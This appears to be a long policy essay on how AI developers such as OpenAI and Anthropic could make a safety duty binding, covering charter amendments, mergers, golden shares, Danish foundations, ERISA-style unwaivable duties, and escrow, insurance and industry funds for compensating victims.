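Clawbacks, which take back pay after a person has received it, avoid some of these problems. US stock exchange rules require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on incorrect accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong, and bar companies from reimbursing the executives. A developer could write a similar rule for directors who approve a release above its risk limit or bypass its safety committee. Holding back part of their pay for five years would be even simpler, because nobody would have to sue to recover it.

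Cancelling pay or taking it back can cost individuals more than a shareholders' suit does. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank took back or cancelled about $180 million of executives' pay, whereas insurers paid the $240 million in cash from the shareholders' suit. But the bank's board acted only after a public scandal, and directors are unlikely to take money from themselves. At an AI developer, the mission-controlling body or another outsider should therefore make the decision, and the amount should be large enough to hurt a director but not to ruin one who is an academic.

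Disqualification would matter more to very rich directors than a financial penalty. British courts can ban unfit directors from running companies for up to 15 years, and around a thousand people a year are banned or agree to be, mostly after small companies fail. In the United States, a banking regulator banned Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from the industry for life in 2020 and made him pay $17.5 million. Insurance can't replace the position a wealthy founder would lose through a ban, but the founder would keep their shares and could still strongly influence their successor.

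## Can the duty be waived, amended or escaped?

A penalty for breaking a safety rule is useless if the company can repeal the rule first. In Delaware, a board and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally delete a duty to put safety first from the charter, and they can also avoid the duty in several ways without amending the clause. Founders can block most of these methods by giving someone else a veto. OpenAI has done this more thoroughly than the law required, but the nonprofit that holds the veto is free to give it up. A legislature can go further and make a duty impossible to waive, as American pension law shows.

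### Deleting the clause

A corporate charter can be amended, so it is not a "forever" contract, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* puts it. Only the directors can propose an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* expressly lets a company change its purposes this way. A company can amend its charter almost overnight, as craigslist did.

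The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required a public benefit corporation (PBC) to get the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock before it could delete or change its public benefit, or merge into a company without the same one. In July 2020 the legislature cut the threshold to a simple majority, both for companies becoming PBCs and for those giving up the status, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) explained. Investors with 40 per cent of the votes can therefore no longer block an exit, unless their company's charter sets the higher threshold. Such a clause is fairly secure, because under section 242 shareholders can repeal a supermajority requirement only by the same supermajority.

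At Anthropic, the more important safeguard may be the board's power to refuse to propose an amendment. The founders' 50.1 per cent of general votes would satisfy the ordinary statutory majority, though the charter may require more. Directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could still refuse to propose an amendment as long as they hold a majority of the seats.

Elon Musk's xAI has already given up its status as a benefit corporation. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation whose purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report. xAI ended the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds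 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The loss to safety was probably small, since the status had never obliged xAI's directors to put safety first. But xAI had dropped its public commitments about a year after making them, and the press did not report it until 2025.

### Going round the clause

A veto over "amendments" may not cover a merger. A company can set up an empty subsidiary with a different charter and merge into it, and the old charter disappears although nobody has amended it. The Delaware Code requires only a majority vote of the outstanding stock for this. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), the Court of Chancery held that preferred shareholders who could vote on changes to their rights had no vote on a merger that changed them. Lawyers responded by writing mergers into such clauses. When Avatex tried to get rid of its preferred stock by merging into a shell named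 Xetava, the Delaware Supreme Court gave the preferred holders a vote, because their clause covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" (*Elliott Associates v. Avatex*, 1998).

This drafting point matters for OpenAI. The nonprofit is the only holder of the PBC's Class N stock, and according to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the PBC needs its written approval to amend Article III of the charter, which contains the mission and the mission-only clause. The words about mergers appear in a separate veto, over changes that disproportionately harm the Class N holder's rights. As the memorandum summarises these vetoes, a merger that kept those rights but dropped the mission might not need the nonprofit's approval unless it counted as a sale of the company. The PBC's directors would have to approve the merger first, so the nonprofit could still stop it by replacing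 them.

A corporation needs the same majority to convert into an LLC or into a corporation of another state, with new governing documents. Section 266 of the Delaware Code applies a charter's restrictions on mergers to conversions as well, but only if the company was incorporated before August 2022. OpenAI Group PBC was incorporated later, so the restrictions in its documents cover conversions only if they mention them or are worded broadly enough to include them. A conversion can also end a duty without a vote to repeal it. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that OpenAI's old mission-first duty would end with the LLC unless the new charter restored it.

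A company can change the law governing its directors' duties by reincorporating in another state. TripAdvisor's board decided to move the company from Delaware to Nevada, where directors are harder to sue, and minority shareholders objected. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the deferential business judgment rule because the directors were not escaping any existing or threatened lawsuit. An AI developer that left Delaware before a safety dispute arose could expect the same deference.

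A board can also escape the duty by moving the work to a subsidiary, without amending the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, selling substantially all of a company's assets requires a majority vote of stockholders, but transferring them to a wholly owned subsidiary requires no vote unless the charter says otherwise. Suppose a developer moves its best model into such a subsidiary, which then issues new shares to investors who elect its board. The safety clause would still bind the developer's directors, but they would no longer run the model's development.

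OpenAI moved its research into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, though the nonprofit kept control. The Class N stock now gives the nonprofit a veto over any sale of "material assets" by the PBC and its subsidiaries. The veto might not cover a long licence, or a project that departing researchers restart elsewhere.

### New words for the mission and the safety policy

Ebrahim found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, released in November 2025 (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). In its filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI had described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission in the 2024 filing was only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) compared all the filings and found some mention of safety in every earlier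 one (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

Dropping the word from the tax form didn't change what the PBC's directors must consider, because their duties come from the charter. OpenAI seems to have brought the form into line with a purpose it already had, since Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* had quoted the shorter wording from the nonprofit's articles in April 2025, seven months before the filing came out. Ebrahim therefore goes too far when he reads the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He is more convincing when he says that boards will be hard to hold to account for safety if their mission does not explicitly mention it.

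The legal mission can change too. By default, the board of a Delaware nonprofit without members can amend its certificate on its own. The memorandum fixes the nonprofit's mission only "as of the Recapitalization", and the 21 days' notice to California's attorney general covers only changes to the PBC's mission. A board that wanted to loosen the mission could therefore amend the nonprofit's certificate first, then tell the attorney general that it was only updating the PBC's charter to match. Charity law would still limit what the nonprofit could do with assets it already holds.

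Anthropic put its most concrete rule about when to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its charter. The policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards that increasingly capable models would need and committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Earlier versions of the policy let the board approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not require the trust's consent. Shareholders did not vote on the rewrite, and it did not change the directors' legal duties. Anthropic could have made the pledge harder to drop under competitive pressure by writing it into the charter and giving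 the trust a veto over any change.

### When the enforcer lets go

A duty is easiest to escape when whoever can enforce it does nothing. Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit keeps its control of the PBC and its vetoes only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and whether to give up that stock "is in the control of the NFP Board". The attorney general should get notice if giving up the stock amounts to a change of control, but he would have to go to court to prevent it.

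Financial pressure may also force enforcers to give in. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that even guardians who sincerely care about the public may yield to investors and suppliers if the company would otherwise fail. In late 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit. A guardian can veto a restructuring but can't make investors fund the company again.

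Shareholders can waive in advance their right to sue. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023), the Court of Chancery accepted that experienced investors could promise not to sue over a particular kind of sale, though the promise could not excuse deliberate wrongdoing. A promise never to sue over safety would probably be too broad, but a narrower one might be enforceable. Since only large shareholders can enforce a private PBC's balancing duty, waivers from a few of them would remove most of the possible plaintiffs.

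### What each lock stops

| Way out | Who must agree by default | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the clause or give up PBC status | Board and a majority of votes | A higher vote, or another body's veto |
| Merge, convert or move to another state | Board and a majority of votes | A veto that names all three |
| Move the work to a subsidiary | Board | A veto over transfers and licences, or the same clause in each subsidiary's charter |
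| Reword a nonprofit's mission | The nonprofit's board | Consent from an outside body |
| Rewrite a safety policy | Board | Putting the rule in the charter |
| Stop enforcing the duty | Nobody | A second, independent enforcer |

Delaware law automatically gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm the class's "powers, preferences, or special rights", but this doesn't cover rights that all stockholders share. Fox and Snap amended their charters in 2022 to protect officers from some claims for damages, and holders of non-voting Class A shares sued because they had not been given a vote. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) reports that the court upheld the amendments in January 2024, because the ability to sue an officer belongs to stockholders generally. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would need the trust's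 vote to remove the trust's power to elect directors, but the statute alone probably wouldn't give the trust a vote on rewording the company's public benefit. The vetoes attached to OpenAI's Class N stock fill that gap.

Class N works like a golden share, a share with little or no claim on profits whose holder can veto certain decisions. The search engine Ecosia gave one to the Purpose Foundation in 2018 so that its owners could never sell the company for their own gain. The holder can block only the decisions listed in the share's terms, and how well the veto works depends on who holds it. The Purpose Foundation doesn't run Ecosia, but most of the people who would cast OpenAI's veto also sit on the board whose decisions they would be vetoing.

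A perpetual purpose trust can hold a company's voting shares. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the clothing company, put all its voting stock in such a trust and gave the non-voting shares to an environmental organisation, so no investor can vote to undo the arrangement. Patagonia could do this because it did not need to raise tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic needed outside money, and a supermajority of its stockholders can end its trust.

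An attorney general is a tougher obstacle when the law requires consent and not just notice. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled Hershey, the chocolate maker, tried to sell the company, and Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, got a court order halting the sale, and the trustees gave up. Fisher was running for governor, and people in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and did nothing for the needy children the trust was meant to support. An official with a veto can block a change of control, but may do so for reasons that have little to do with the mission.

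### Danish industrial foundations

Danish foundations combine several of these safeguards. A founder gives a controlling stake in a company to a foundation and can't take it back. The foundation has no owners or members, and its charter may require it to keep control of the company. The Danish Business Authority supervises it, must approve changes to its charter and can remove board members who neglect their duties. Such foundations control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk.

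*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. This research is often quoted as showing that about 60 per cent of them survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed foundation-owned companies performed no worse than their peers.

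Some of the difference in survival probably arises because founders tend to hand over companies that are already successful, and because a foundation that is forbidden to sell its company protects it from takeover. Neither study tested whether foundations sacrifice profit for the public. Foundations can also use their control for commercial reasons, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in October 2025 when it forced out most of the drug company's independent directors because it wanted a faster recovery in the business. But the studies are evidence against the fear that a permanent controlling owner will ruin a business, which is one of the main arguments against locks.

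The charters of Danish foundations can also be amended. Carlsberg's foundation once had to own more than half of the brewer's capital. A 2007 change to its charter lowered the minimum to a quarter, as long as the foundation kept a majority of the votes, which allowed Carlsberg to issue shares to help pay for a huge acquisition. Like these Danish owners, OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board, and it holds about a quarter of the shares, but it does not need a regulator's permission to change its own purpose.

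### The pension duty that no contract can remove

The most complete model of an unwaivable duty is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private-sector pension plans in the United States. Congress passed it after several plans failed to pay the pensions they had promised. For instance, thousands of car workers lost most or all of their pensions when Studebaker closed its Indiana plant in 1963.

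Section 404 requires anyone who controls a plan to act "solely in the interest" of its members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying the plan's reasonable expenses. Like OpenAI's mission-only clause, it forbids weighing another group's interests. But OpenAI's clause applies because the company adopted it, while section 404 overrides whatever the employer writes. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the documents of a bank's plan required it to invest mainly in the bank's own stock, which fell sharply. The Supreme Court held that such an instruction does not excuse an imprudent investment.

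ERISA's other sections rule out the ways Delaware directors escape liability. Under section 409, a person who breaches the duty must personally make good the plan's losses and hand over any profit, and a judge can remove them. Section 410 voids any agreement that relieves them of liability, so ERISA has no equivalent of an exculpation clause. Any plan member can sue, as can the Secretary of Labor, and there is no 2 per cent ownership requirement.

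Donovan v. Bierwirth (1982) shows how the duty applies to people with two roles. Three officers of the aircraft maker Grumman were also trustees of its pension plan. When another company, LTV, tried to take over Grumman, the trustees spent the plan's money on more than a million Grumman shares, which helped defeat the bid. The appeals court held that the trustees had to decide with "an eye single" to the members' interests, and should have taken independent advice or stepped aside. Most of OpenAI's directors would have trouble meeting that standard.

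ERISA still allows insurance, so trustees who are held personally liable are rarely ruined financially. If the plan buys the policy, the insurer must be able to recover what it pays from the person at fault. This condition doesn't apply if the employer or the trustee buys the policy. The employer can also indemnify trustees out of its own funds.

Under pension law, an employer also owes no duty of loyalty when it decides to change or close a plan, because it is acting as the plan's founder and not as a trustee. It still can't take away pensions that members have already earned. Courts do catch some abuses. In *Varity v. Howe* (1996), a manufacturer moved its loss-making businesses into a new subsidiary, which was insolvent from its first day, and persuaded about 1,500 employees to transfer by assuring them that their benefits were safe. The Supreme Court held that the company had broken its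 duty by lying to the employees, and let them return to the old plan. An AI developer that moved dangerous work to a subsidiary with weaker rules would be trying something similar.

A duty to humanity would be harder to enforce than a duty to pensioners, because a pension plan's members are identifiable and a judge can work out what they lost. But the ban on exculpatory terms and the rule that the duty overrides the governing documents don't depend on identifying beneficiaries or calculating their losses. A legislature could apply both to a requirement as simple as a maximum level of risk.

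### Why leave a way out?

The first argument against making the duty permanent is that its drafters cannot foresee how AI will change. Someone who wrote a permanent AI safety rule in 2019 would not have known about agents that break into other companies' computers, and might have chosen a test that is now useless. Charity law has many rules that outlived their purpose. Bryan Mullanphy, a mayor of St Louis who died in 1851, left money for poor emigrants passing through on their way to settle in the West. When those emigrants stopped coming, the trustees had to ask judges to let them help other travellers.

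A permanent rule could also do harm even while people still understand it. If a developer had to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind, a less careful competitor might reach dangerous capabilities first. This is roughly the worry behind Anthropic's rewrite. Weiss adds that unusual structures can deter the investors and staff that responsible development needs.

The opposing argument is that a safety duty matters only when it costs money, which is also when people want to change it. Anthropic dropped its pledge during intense competition. OpenAI proposed to give up its mission-first rule soon after accepting money that depended on a restructuring. Some of their reasons may have been good, but a company under that pressure is poorly placed to judge them. Investors also push harder against a rule they think they can remove. If they knew that neither the board nor the founders could repeal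 it, they would have to decide whether to invest with the rule in place.

Both arguments have force, but they apply to different parts of a rule. Ignorance is a good reason not to freeze a particular test or number, but a much weaker reason to let a company decide mid-dispute that shareholders' returns count in safety decisions after all. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses systemic risk, but lets the European Commission change that number without rewriting the developer's duties.

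### Delays, outside consent and a price for leaving

An invented example helps to compare the middle options. A charter limits how risky a released model may be, and the board wants to lift the limit. There is a 50% chance that the limit is out of date and that keeping it would cost society $400 million a year for ten years. Otherwise, the limit still matters, and lifting it would add $3 billion of expected harm.

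| Rule for changing the limit | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|
| Nobody can ever lift it | $2 billion |
| Board and majority can lift it at once | $1.5 billion |
| One-year delay, and nobody objects | $1.7 billion |
| One-year delay, and outsiders stop half the harmful changes | $950 million |
| Outside approver who decides one case in five wrongly | $700 million |

On these figures, a delay is worse than no protection if nobody uses the time, and better only if it stops more than about 13 per cent of harmful changes. A company that adopts a waiting period should therefore publish the proposed change and its reasons on the first day, and tell the attorney general and any regulator. The 21 days California has under the OpenAI memorandum are enough time to read a document and ask for an injunction, but not for independent experts to test a model.

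Requiring outside consent works better here, but only if the approver is competent. If it decided more than about 27 per cent of cases wrongly, the well-used delay would be better. The approver needs technical staff, access to test results and no stake in the company, which rules out most shareholders and perhaps an attorney general whose state depends on the company's taxes. It should also be required to give written reasons, so that others could tell whether it was being careful or merely obstructive. In an emergency, the charter could let the approver suspend a rule for 90 days. The rule would then return unless the company had gone through the full procedure.

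A company could also make it expensive to drop the duty. Ebrahim notes that when Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80 per cent of its equity to a health foundation. A developer's charter could similarly require it to issue a large block of shares to an independent safety foundation if it dropped its priority duty. Directors could still abandon the duty if it became harmful, but shareholders would have little financial reason to ask them to.

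## Can assets be set aside to back the duty?

Health Net had to give 80 per cent of its equity to a foundation, and those shares were valuable because the business was healthy. An AI developer's shares might be worth very little after the kind of accident a safety duty is meant to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside large blocks of their own stock for public purposes, but neither has announced that any of it is for overseeing safety or compensating victims. Cash or government bonds held by an independent trustee would back the duty much better. They could pay for oversight and for a serious accident, though not for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

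### What the money is for

A developer might set assets aside to keep wealth meant for its mission away from shareholders, to guarantee money for safety work, or to pay people its models injure. These aims can conflict. Suppose a developer gives $10 billion to a separate foundation for safety research. The developer's managers can no longer spend the money on data centres, and the research can continue even if the developer goes bankrupt. But people injured by one of the developer's models can't claim the money, because it no longer belongs to the developer.

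Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman call this kind of separation asset partitioning. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), they argue that it is the most important thing company law provides, because people could not easily create it by contract. A shareholder's personal creditors can't seize the company's machines, just as limited liability stops the company's creditors from seizing the shareholder's house.

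Limited liability also protects the OpenAI Foundation as a shareholder in the PBC. If the foundation sold $50 billion of its stock and bought government bonds, people harmed by an OpenAI model would normally have no claim on the bonds unless they showed that the foundation itself was legally responsible.

### Ways to lock assets up

A charity may earn profits but may not distribute them to the people who control it. If it closes, whatever remains after paying its creditors goes to another charity. These rules keep the OpenAI Foundation's wealth away from OpenAI's investors, but they don't reserve any of it for safety, because the foundation can spend money on anything that furthers its broad mission. A charitable trust can be much narrower, so that trustees who hold money for testing dangerous models can't spend it on hospitals.

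Britain's community interest companies have an asset lock even though many have shareholders. Such a company must get full market value for its assets unless it transfers them for the community's benefit or to another body with a lock. Dividends to private shareholders can't exceed 35 per cent of the profits available for distribution. If the company closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another locked body.

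Under these rules, a developer with $10 billion of distributable profits could pay private investors at most $3.5 billion, and few of them would supply tens of billions of dollars on those terms. Victims could still claim against the company's assets, however, because the lock does not apply to creditors.

British banking law separates a banking group's activities but lets them keep the same owner. Since 2019, the largest banks have had to put ordinary deposits and payments in a separate company, which has its own capital and board and can't do most kinds of investment banking. The rule now applies to groups with more than £35 billion of core deposits. It is meant to keep people's bank accounts working if the trading business fails.

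An AI developer also does some work that should continue after a bankruptcy. Someone would have to guard its models against theft, monitor those still in use and make sure nobody sold a dangerous one to the highest bidder. A subsidiary with its own board, enough cash to run for two years and control of the model files could do this.

The developer should set the assets aside early, whatever legal arrangement it uses. Money that a company holds in trust for others generally stays out of its bankruptcy, but creditors can ask a court to reverse a transfer made when the company was already failing.

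### The judgment-proof problem

Money for victims can also make a disaster less likely. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Let H be the harm, A the company's assets and d the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of disaster. The precaution saves society d × H on average, but it saves the company only d × A if A is smaller than H. This is why the $100 billion developer in the delayed-release example counted only a tenth of the benefit of preventing a $1 trillion disaster.

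Such a company also has little financial reason to make a disaster smaller. If its engineers found a way to reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, its shareholders would gain nothing, because they would lose everything either way.

Setting money aside improves shareholders' incentives only if it makes them lose more in a disaster. Suppose they put $50 billion of new money into an account and get it back after ten years if there has been no disaster. They then have $150 billion at stake instead of $100 billion, so they take into account 15 per cent of a $1 trillion harm instead of 10 per cent. If the company fills the account from its existing cash, the total at stake stays the same, but managers can't spend the money before victims need it. An irrevocable gift to charity doesn't improve incentives, because the shareholders lose that money whether or not there is a disaster.

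In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, while the developer can still afford them. Nobody would have to set aside a trillion dollars. But there may be no smaller accident before the catastrophe, and a judge would have to estimate how bad a near miss might have been.

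### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The previous month, Taylor (2025) had said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the stake at close to $200 billion.

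The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI didn't give the number of shares in its announcement. The warrant pays out only if the company does extremely well, so it is useless as a reserve to cover a disaster.

Before the restructuring, investors' returns had a ceiling. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit. An invented example shows how this compares with a fixed stake. Assume that the caps allowed all investors together to take $1 trillion, and leave out the warrant:

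| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is better for the nonprofit than the caps were if OpenAI is very successful, but the caps would have been better if it became richer than any company in history, which is the outcome they were designed for. Not For Private Gain counts their removal as a loss but accepts that the stake lets the foundation start spending sooner. Neither arrangement would produce much money after a disaster.

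At the restructuring, OpenAI announced that its foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. In March 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain points out that this is less than 1 per cent of the foundation's stake in OpenAI, while a private foundation would have to spend 5 per cent. Five per cent of $200 billion would be $10 billion.

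The foundation's grant areas are life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and support for communities. Some of the resilience money may pay for safety research. But none of these areas is oversight of OpenAI's own models or compensation for victims.

The foundation could probably help victims as an act of charity. It could not simply pay the PBC's legal debts, because a charity may not use its money to rescue private shareholders. The safest way would be to pay victims only what they had failed to recover from the PBC.

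Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about the foundation's ordinary spending. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses, which suggests that OpenAI's business might have paid too. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies give the federal government a 5 per cent stake, without saying whose shares it would use. If the shares came from the foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its holding.

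### Anthropic's fund and pledges

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. For every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2 per cent, but it doesn't have to. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the fund has received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. It puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share, one and a half times the offering price.

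The fund is an LLC that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, but that flexibility weakens the fund's commitment to its purpose. A sole owner can normally rewrite an LLC's rules, so Anthropic could later change what the fund is for unless someone outside the company has a veto. In its announcement, Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, Anthropic promised to explain the fund's governance in the following months.

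The fund also adds almost nothing to what victims could claim, because it belongs to Anthropic and holds Anthropic's own stock. Even without the fund, the company could issue new shares to raise money for victims. The fund would help only if it sold shares before a disaster and kept the cash for victims.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the pledge at about $112 billion and, as its title indicates, the founders can withdraw it. Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic will match early employees' gifts three for one and newer employees' gifts one for one. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares for this. UA.News reports that TechCrunch estimates the gifts at about $23 billion from employees and $53 billion from the company, depending on the share price and on whether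 employees keep their promises.

Together, the fund, the pledges and the matching programme cover roughly a fifth of Anthropic's shares. The company has suggested that the fund might donate large sums to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers whose jobs AI threatens. It says its own safety research will stay inside the business. Some employees' donations will probably go to AI safety organisations, which may do useful research but would have no authority over Anthropic's board. Victims might one day be among the groups paid, but nothing in the announcement requires it.

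### Stock falls when victims need it

If a $200 billion stake in a developer lost 80 per cent of its value after a disaster, the remaining $40 billion would cover four cents of every dollar of a $1 trillion harm. Even this figure is optimistic, because shareholders are paid only after creditors. If the developer owed its victims far more than it owned, its stock should be worth nothing. Trying to sell $40 billion of stock during a panic would also push the price down further.

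After its power lines started the Camp Fire in November 2018, for example, the Californian utility PG&E saw its shares lose more than 80 per cent of their value in about ten weeks, and it filed for bankruptcy. The settlement promised fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E stock, but when the plan took effect in 2020, the stock was worth about a third less than intended. The victims' trust had to wait for the price to recover, and it eventually paid about 70 per cent of approved claims. PG&E could recover because Californians still needed electricity, but an AI developer's customers might leave for good.

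Anthropic's stock price has already moved a great deal without any accident. It closed at just over $97 on its first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so the fund's 850 million shares lost nearly $7 billion of value in a day.

The obvious remedy is to sell some of the stock while the price is high. If the OpenAI Foundation moved $50 billion into government bonds, the same 80 per cent fall would leave it with $80 billion instead of $40 billion. It would give up some growth but keep control of the PBC, because that control comes from its separate Class N stock. Selling that much will be easier once OpenAI's shares trade publicly.

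### What nuclear operators set aside

Before closing a reactor, American nuclear operators must show that they can pay to dismantle it. Most do this through a decommissioning trust, in which an outside trustee holds money that the operator can't use for anything else. In recent years these trusts have held more than $70 billion in total. Federal rules stop many of them from buying the securities of their own operator or of other reactor owners, except through broad investment funds. By contrast, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's fund each have nearly all their assets invested in the company whose failure they might need to pay for.

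A nuclear decommissioning trust works because the reactor is certain to close one day and the cost is predictable. Securing and retiring an AI developer's models after a bankruptcy would be a similar expense, so a trust would suit it well. Setting money aside for victims of a disaster is much harder, because nobody knows whether one will happen or how much it would cost.

For accidents, nuclear operators rely on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 for another 40 years. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. With roughly 95 reactors taking part, the calculation is:

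- contributions from owners: 95 × $166 million = about $15.8 billion
- total with insurance: $15.8 billion + $0.5 billion = about $16.3 billion

Most of the pool is money that owners have promised to pay, not cash already set aside. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years. The pool is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2023 Japan's government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $150 billion. If damages exceed the limit, American operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to help.

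Critics call that limit a subsidy, and in Shavell's terms it makes the whole industry judgment-proof above $16.3 billion. But because operators share the bill, each has a reason to care how carefully the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose experts inspect its members' plants. AI developers that had to pay for one another's disasters would have a similar reason to scrutinize one another's testing.

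### Cash, bonds, insurance or an industry fund

The simplest way for an AI developer to back the duty is to put cash in escrow. An independent trustee would hold it in government bonds and pay victims under rules the developer couldn't change. Anthropic can afford this. Zinner reports that the company's share sales should add about $117 billion after costs to the $131.8 billion it already had. An escrow of $25 billion would take about a tenth of the total. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5 per cent. If safe bonds earn 4 per cent, the escrow would cost the company 4.5 per cent a year, or about $1.1 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

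Without an escrow, the cash may be gone by the time anyone needs it. Anthropic has promised to spend several times that amount on computing, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left.

A catastrophe bond raises the money from investors instead. They put, say, $10 billion into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster occurs, their money goes to the victims. The bond would cost the developer $600 million a year if it paid investors 6 percentage points above the safe rate. The market for such bonds is only a little over $50 billion, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and investors may refuse to cover a risk that nobody can model. The contract would also have to define the disaster clearly enough to avoid years of legal dispute.

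A developer should avoid a bond backed only by its own promise. American states let Peabody, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources guarantee the clean-up of their mines this way. All three went bankrupt in 2015 or 2016, with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

Insurance has an advantage over cash because an insurer that stands to lose money will inspect the developer's work and charge more for bad practice. But there is very little of it. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some of its sources put the figure lower. At most, that would pay for 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster. Even in the nuclear industry, with nearly 70 years of experience, private cover stops at $500 million a site.

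An industry fund could be larger, but frontier AI has far fewer companies than nuclear power has reactors. If five developers each promised $20 billion, the fund would have $100 billion in pledges. The developer that caused the disaster probably couldn't pay, which leaves $80 billion, and the others' share prices might collapse at the same time. Collecting cash in advance avoids relying on these pledges but takes time. If the five developers had combined annual revenue of $200 billion, a 2 per cent levy on it would raise $4 billion a year and take 25 years to reach $100 billion, ignoring interest.

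In 2019, California created an advance fund for wildfires with three large electricity companies. It was designed to reach $21 billion, half from the companies and half from their customers. The Eaton Fire of January 2025 threatened to use up all of it, and legislators agreed that year to add $18 billion.

| Backing | Cost to the developer | Independence from the developer | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
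| Its own stock | Low | Poor, because the value falls with the company | Huge on paper, little after a disaster |
| Cash in escrow | About $1.1 billion a year for $25 billion | Good, with an outside trustee | Tens of billions |
| Catastrophe bond | About $600 million a year for $10 billion | Good | $10 billion at most, if investors agree |
| Insurance | A premium that depends on the risk | Good, and the insurer inspects | Hundreds of millions |
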